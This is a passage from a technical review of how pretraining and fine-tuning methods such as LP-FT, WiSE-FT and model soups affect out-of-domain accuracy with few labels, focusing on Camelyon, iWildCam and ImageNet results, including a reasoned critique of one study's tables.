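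*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* reports that a convolutional network trained from scratch on all 302,436 Camelyon patches reached 96.6% at familiar hospitals but only 78.7% at the new hospital that Singh and colleagues used for testing. DINO scored almost eight points higher there with about 1% of the labels, which gives a sense of how much pretraining helps. Singh and colleagues left out the fifth hospital to save computation, so their Camelyon ranking comes from one new hospital, apparently the easier one. The network trained from scratch scored 67.3% at the fifth hospital, about 11 points lower than at the one they used, so the pretrained networks could also rank differently there.

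### Newer and specialised networks

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from ImageNet, they could not test self-supervised pretraining on images from the same field as the task. Pathology researchers have since pretrained many networks this way, using large archives of unlabelled slides, but the features these networks learn often still vary with the hospital a slide came from.

*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compares 20 pathology foundation models on Camelyon. Prov-GigaPath's features predicted the type of tissue with a balanced accuracy of 97.9% and the hospital with 99.0%. The models' scores varied widely on an index that is higher when features group images by tissue more than by hospital, with GenBio-PathFM at 0.842 and MUSK at 0.366. A head trained on features like Prov-GigaPath's can use information about the hospital, so extra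 labels from the same hospitals could do harm.

Pretraining on more slides does not guarantee a better result. The network introduced in *HERO* (2026) was pretrained on about 575,000 slides from three types of scanner and had the highest score on a similar index, although the next-best networks were pretrained on much larger archives. Both papers' indices describe the features themselves, so they do not show how accurate a classifier would be after training on a few thousand labels.

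General-purpose networks have also improved since 2023. DINOv3, a successor to DINO, learned from 1.7 billion natural images. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) froze it, trained tumour detectors on slides from an earlier Camelyon collection and tested them at hospitals outside that collection. DINOv3 did worse than the pathology networks UNI and CONCH, and Liu and colleagues list whole tissue slides among the areas where its features degrade. The earlier collection has only 399 slides with one label each, so labels were scarce in a sense, but each label covered a whole slide, and the team did not vary the number of labels.

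DINOv3 transferred poorly to tissue slides but well to chest X-rays, where its lead over older pretraining carried over to other institutions. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), it remained the best starting point for both network designs on both external datasets at the higher image resolution. In the best case, the score fell by one point, from 79.3 to 78.3. The experiment varied the pretraining and the image resolution, not the number of labels.

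Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested image-text models on difficult photographs, pictures with misleading words on them and generated images of animals in odd scenes. Google's SigLIP2, a newer rival to CLIP, beat it in nearly every case. The classification tests were zero-shot, so the models used no training labels. CLIP did not keep its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet when it was switched to a head trained on a few photographs, so SigLIP2 may not keep its lead either.

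## Whether fine-tuning methods still help with few labels

Most of the comparisons so far left the pretrained network frozen. Fine-tuning the whole network can make it more accurate, but it can also erase the features that made it robust. Singh and colleagues tested four methods meant to prevent that. They concluded that only WiSE-FT, applied to CLIP, improved robustness significantly on all three datasets and across data sizes. That conclusion is correct by the study's own rule, but their tables give less support to their preferred explanation, that averaging weights caused the improvement.

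### How the methods work

LP-FT trains the head alone before fine-tuning the whole network. A new head starts with random weights, so its first predictions are poor, and updating the whole network to correct them could disturb the features learned in pretraining.

WiSE-FT combines two versions of the same network, weight by weight:

θ = (1 − α)·θ0 + α·θ1

Here θ0 stands for the zero-shot model's weights, θ1 for the fine-tuned model's weights, and α for the share given to the fine-tuned model. Singh and colleagues normally used α = 0.5. At α = 1, the formula gives the fine-tuned model unchanged. MSN and DINO have no zero-shot version, so for them the team averaged the weights from LP-FT's first and second stages.

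For each model soup, the team fine-tuned nine networks with different settings, such as learning rates, and left a network out of the average if adding it did not raise in-domain accuracy. On iWildCam, this "greedy" soup worked much better than averaging all nine.

RobustViT, by Chefer and colleagues, fine-tunes the network to base its prediction on the object in the picture. A separate program first outlines the object without using labels. Tissue patches have no central object to outline, and Hoffman's team used RobustViT only on ImageNet.

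In the CLIP experiments, LP-FT and the soups started from a head trained on the labelled images, while WiSE-FT started from one built from text descriptions.

### Results on the three datasets

The table shows τ, the out-of-domain accuracy in points that each method gained over the reference, with MSN as the pretrained network.

| Dataset and method | Smallest set | Middle set | Largest low-shot set | Full data |
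|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, LP-FT | 1.75 | 1.97 | 2.70 | −0.61 |
| ImageNet, WiSE-FT | 3.94 | 4.90 | 5.44 | −0.86 |
| ImageNet, model soup | 4.41 | 4.58 | 5.27 | −10.58 |
| ImageNet, RobustViT | 5.32 | 5.70 | 5.51 | 1.13 |
| iWildCam, LP-FT | 0.32 | 2.62 | 6.21 | −0.17 |
| iWildCam, WiSE-FT | 0.00 | 3.96 | 3.65 | −5.87 |
| iWildCam, model soup | −0.37 | 2.99 | 5.57 | −0.14 |
| Camelyon, LP-FT | 2.46 | −3.15 | 0.99 | 7.48 |
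| Camelyon, WiSE-FT | 2.44 | −2.77 | 1.87 | 12.66 |
| Camelyon, model soup | 2.93 | −1.96 | 2.84 | 11.68 |

On ImageNet, the methods nearly always helped with few labels. Every τ was positive, and so was every ρ except LP-FT's at the largest low-shot size (−0.39). With full data, only RobustViT improved both scores, although the full-data reference is also harder to beat. With CLIP, all three methods the team tried had positive scores at every size. The full-data CLIP scores come from other papers, and the soup's score is for a different version of CLIP.

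On iWildCam, the MSN networks usually became more accurate at new sites, but not by more than their in-domain accuracy predicted. Only WiSE-FT and the soup at the middle size had both scores above zero. More surprisingly, LP-FT with CLIP failed with full data, where its τ was −6.09, but gained 6.24 points with 1,370 pictures, where its ρ was also positive. Rejecting the method because of its full-data score would have meant missing a useful option for small datasets.

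Camelyon shows the opposite mismatch. With full data, all three methods gained between 7.48 and 12.66 points over the MSN reference, but at the middle size all three lost between 1.96 and 3.15 points. With DINO, LP-FT and WiSE-FT gained 8.57 and 10.13 points with full data but lost accuracy at every low-shot size. This is the best evidence that success with full data may not carry over to low-shot settings.

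However, some of LP-FT's full-data gain on Camelyon may come from its lower learning rate. LP-FT used 0.0001 and the reference network used 0.001, and a high learning rate can itself reduce robustness. On iWildCam, where both used the same learning rate and training length, LP-FT barely changed full-data accuracy (−0.17 points).

### What made WiSE-FT with CLIP work

Singh and colleagues repeated the CLIP experiments on iWildCam and Camelyon. The table shows out-of-domain accuracy, in per cent, averaged over two runs, alongside the single-run MSN reference.

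| Dataset and method | Smallest set | Middle set | Largest low-shot set | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, MSN reference | 14.22 | 21.26 | 23.46 | 39.98 |
| iWildCam, LP-FT | 19.88 | 23.93 | 29.78 | 33.89 |
| iWildCam, model soup | 16.84 | 22.65 | 25.09 | 35.14 |
| iWildCam, WiSE-FT | 22.89 | 31.57 | 35.44 | 44.92 |
| Camelyon, MSN reference | 79.10 | 78.96 | 77.38 | 80.09 |
| Camelyon, LP-FT | 80.80 | 76.78 | 71.03 | 87.71 |
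| Camelyon, model soup | 76.18 | 78.71 | 81.03 | 89.58 |
| Camelyon, WiSE-FT (α = 1) | 88.91 | 86.83 | 87.78 | 94.41 |

WiSE-FT leads in every column. On Camelyon, the team tried α = 0, 0.5 and 1, and chose 1 because it had the best in-domain accuracy. The "WiSE-FT" result there is therefore from an ordinary fine-tuned network with no averaging. At α = 0.5, average accuracy at the new hospital over the low-shot sizes was 59.98%, compared with 87.71% at α = 1. Averaging did so badly because the zero-shot model, which performed at chance, contributed half of the average. The team did not test values between 0.5 and 1, such as 0.9, which might have beaten 1.

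The Camelyon comparison with LP-FT therefore compares two ways of fine-tuning all of CLIP. The team searched the same settings for both, and the methods differ mainly in the starting head. With few labels, the model with the text-built head scored 8 to 17 points higher at the new hospital. It also scored higher at the familiar hospitals, with 91.03% against 76.13% on the largest low-shot set, so much of its advantage comes from better overall learning rather than robustness.

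The text probably gave the network no useful information about tumours, since the same head scored 50.48% in-domain before fine-tuning. A more plausible reason is the scaling used with the text-built head. The team scaled the network's features to a standard length and multiplied the head's weights by a constant from CLIP's pretraining, which may have made fine-tuning more stable. Fine-tuning from a random head with the same scaling would test this.

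On ImageNet, WiSE-FT with CLIP has a τ of 32.77 to 39.17 points in the low-shot runs. Almost all of this comes from CLIP before any fine-tuning. Zero-shot CLIP scored 57.37% on the shifted sets, and WiSE-FT added only 0.5 to 1.0 points. LP-FT, which discards the text-built head, reached about 23% with one image per class and 45% with about 13. For a team sorting everyday objects, keeping the text-built head matters far more than adding a few thousand labels.

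iWildCam is the most favourable case for WiSE-FT as a whole. With few labels it beat LP-FT by 3.0 to 7.6 points and zero-shot CLIP by 6.1 to 18.6. These results used α = 0.5, so averaging may have contributed. Wortsman and colleagues found that it added about six points at new sites when they fine-tuned a larger CLIP model on the full dataset. But Singh and colleagues report no α = 1 result for iWildCam, which leaves no way to separate the averaging from the head.

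The MSN and DINO experiments isolate the effect of averaging better, because their WiSE-FT models reuse the network that LP-FT produced. The effect of averaging alone is therefore WiSE-FT's τ minus LP-FT's. With few labels on ImageNet, averaging added 2.2 to 2.9 points for MSN and 0.1 to 1.2 for DINO. On iWildCam, it lowered accuracy in five of six low-shot comparisons, and by about five points with full data. On Camelyon, its low-shot effect ranged from 0 to 2.1 points. These averages contain no zero-shot weights, so the results don't establish what averaging does for CLIP.

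Singh and colleagues write that weight averaging "seems promising" for closing the gap between low-shot and full-data robustness. Their tables provide at least as much support for starting fine-tuning with the classification head built from CLIP's text embeddings.

### How much the results vary between runs

On the smallest Camelyon set, LP-FT with CLIP scored 80.80% at the new hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.59 over two runs, so one run scored about 74.2% and the other about 87.4%. The MSN reference scored 79.10%, so LP-FT would look harmful in the first run and clearly successful in the second.

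The published scores for this setting also appear to contain an error. The main results table lists WiSE-FT with a ρ of −4.03 and a τ of −4.89, and the model soup with a ρ of 6.59 and a τ of 9.64. These scores would mean that WiSE-FT failed on the smallest Camelyon set, which contradicts the paper's text. Adding each τ to the reference gives 74.21% for WiSE-FT and 88.74% for the soup, but the repeated runs averaged 88.91% for WiSE-FT and 76.18% for the soup.

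The version of the table with DINO as the reference supports the same conclusion. ρ does not depend on the reference, so the two tables should agree on it, but the DINO version lists −4.03 for LP-FT and 6.59 for WiSE-FT. Most likely, some rows slipped down by one, and WiSE-FT's entry should be 6.59 and 9.64. This is an inference from the tables, but it fits the repeated runs and the text. The two versions also seem to use different runs of LP-FT, since its score implies 87.45% in the main table and 74.21% in the DINO version.

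Accuracy on Camelyon was already known to vary widely between training runs. *WILDS* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark, trained the same convolutional network from scratch ten times on the full training set. The standard deviation was 6.4 points at the official test hospital and 3.1 at the hospital that Singh and colleagues used. The 3.1 may understate the variation in their setup, because the WILDS team stopped each run when accuracy at that hospital peaked. Because of the variation, *WILDS* requires ten runs on Camelyon instead of the three it requires on other datasets.

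More runs make each average more reliable, but they don't remove the differences between models. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared many networks on Camelyon and found that those with 95% in-domain accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. The spread was still wide after averaging each model over ten runs.

The MSN losses at Camelyon's middle size, between 1.96 and 3.15 points, are about as large as one standard deviation in the WILDS runs, and Singh and colleagues did not repeat the MSN experiments. The three losses are also not independent, because WiSE-FT reuses LP-FT's network. The DINO results make a real failure more likely, but the size of the loss is uncertain. WiSE-FT's lead over LP-FT with CLIP is more certain. On Camelyon, its low-shot standard deviations were at most 0.36 points out of domain, and its average lead was at least 8 points.

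### Later fine-tuning studies

Later experiments with few labels also support fine-tuning CLIP, but their results on averaging are less consistent. In *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization*, Vogt-Lowell, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained on between 3% and 100% of iWildCam and of a satellite-image dataset from WILDS. They kept CLIP's text encoder during fine-tuning. With 3% of iWildCam, about 3,900 pictures, CLIP scored 18.2 at new sites and an image-only transformer scored 9.7, on a measure that weights every species equally. The two networks differ in more than their use of text, so the gap doesn't isolate the value of the head. The team also chose learning rates by out-of-domain performance, which isn't possible without labels from new sites.

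Vogt-Lowell and colleagues then averaged the weights from the last ten passes of a single training run. Unlike WiSE-FT, this method leaves out the zero-shot weights. On satellite images, it added 1.4 to 3.3 points out of domain with at least 5% of the data. On iWildCam, it made little difference or did harm with up to 30% of the data, and added 0.6 to 2.4 points with 50% or more. Averaging also did little for wildlife pictures with few labels in the MSN and DINO experiments.

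Another option is to leave CLIP frozen and train adapters, small added networks that adjust its features. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (Roschkowski, 2025) trains several adapters with randomly chosen settings and averages their outputs, which reduces the need for a large validation set. The table shows its results with four images per ImageNet class, using a ViT-B version of CLIP and six adapters.

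| | Zero-shot CLIP | Single adapters, average | Averaged adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.50% | 69.92% | 70.92% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.91% | 63.03% | 63.97% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.26% | 47.76% | 48.72% |
| ImageNet-A | 49.95% | 48.27% | 49.01% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.71% | 75.85% | 76.86% |

Averaged adapters beat single adapters on every test set but scored below zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Over the four shifted sets together, they were only about 0.2 points better than zero-shot CLIP. WiSE-FT made a similarly small gain in the study by Singh and colleagues. A few thousand labels seem to add little to CLIP's robustness on everyday objects, even when the fine-tuning method doesn't reduce it.

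Other few-label studies are harder to compare. *Beyond Class Tokens* (2025) trained on 16 images per ImageNet class and reported 57.76% on ImageNet-V2, about one point above the next-best method, and 36.54% on ImageNet-Sketch, about half a point above. It did not compare against WiSE-FT or LP-FT. *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (2026) addresses a different problem, in which a model trained on some classes must recognise others.

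With more labels, the case for weight averaging on ImageNet is stronger. In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started from the text-built head and trained CLIP on 100 images per class, about eight times the largest low-shot set. Fine-tuning the whole network gave 42.5% on four shifted sets, while eight methods that train only a small share of the weights scored between 54.7% and 56.9%, with similar in-domain accuracy. So the text-built head does not protect CLIP's robustness by itself, at least on ImageNet with this many labels. When Mai and colleagues applied the weight-averaging method WiSE-FT, the fully fine-tuned network overtook the other methods both in-domain and under shift.

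When all of ImageNet is used for training, another method, TPGM, performs about as well as WiSE-FT. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) compared ways of fine-tuning CLIP, using a ViT-B version that cuts images into larger patches than the one Singh and colleagues tested. On unaltered images from ImageNet-V2, Sketch, R and A, WiSE-FT averages 50.2%, compared with 47.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 49.9% for zero-shot CLIP. TPGM, which limits how far the weights can move from their pretrained values, averages 50.8%. It also keeps more in-domain accuracy, 74.1% compared with 70.2% for WiSE-FT. WiSE-FT has the highest summary score for shifted data in the paper, but that score appears to include eight datasets unrelated to ImageNet. Limiting how far the weights can move might also help with a small training set, which a network can easily overfit, but these results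 come from training on more than a million labelled images.
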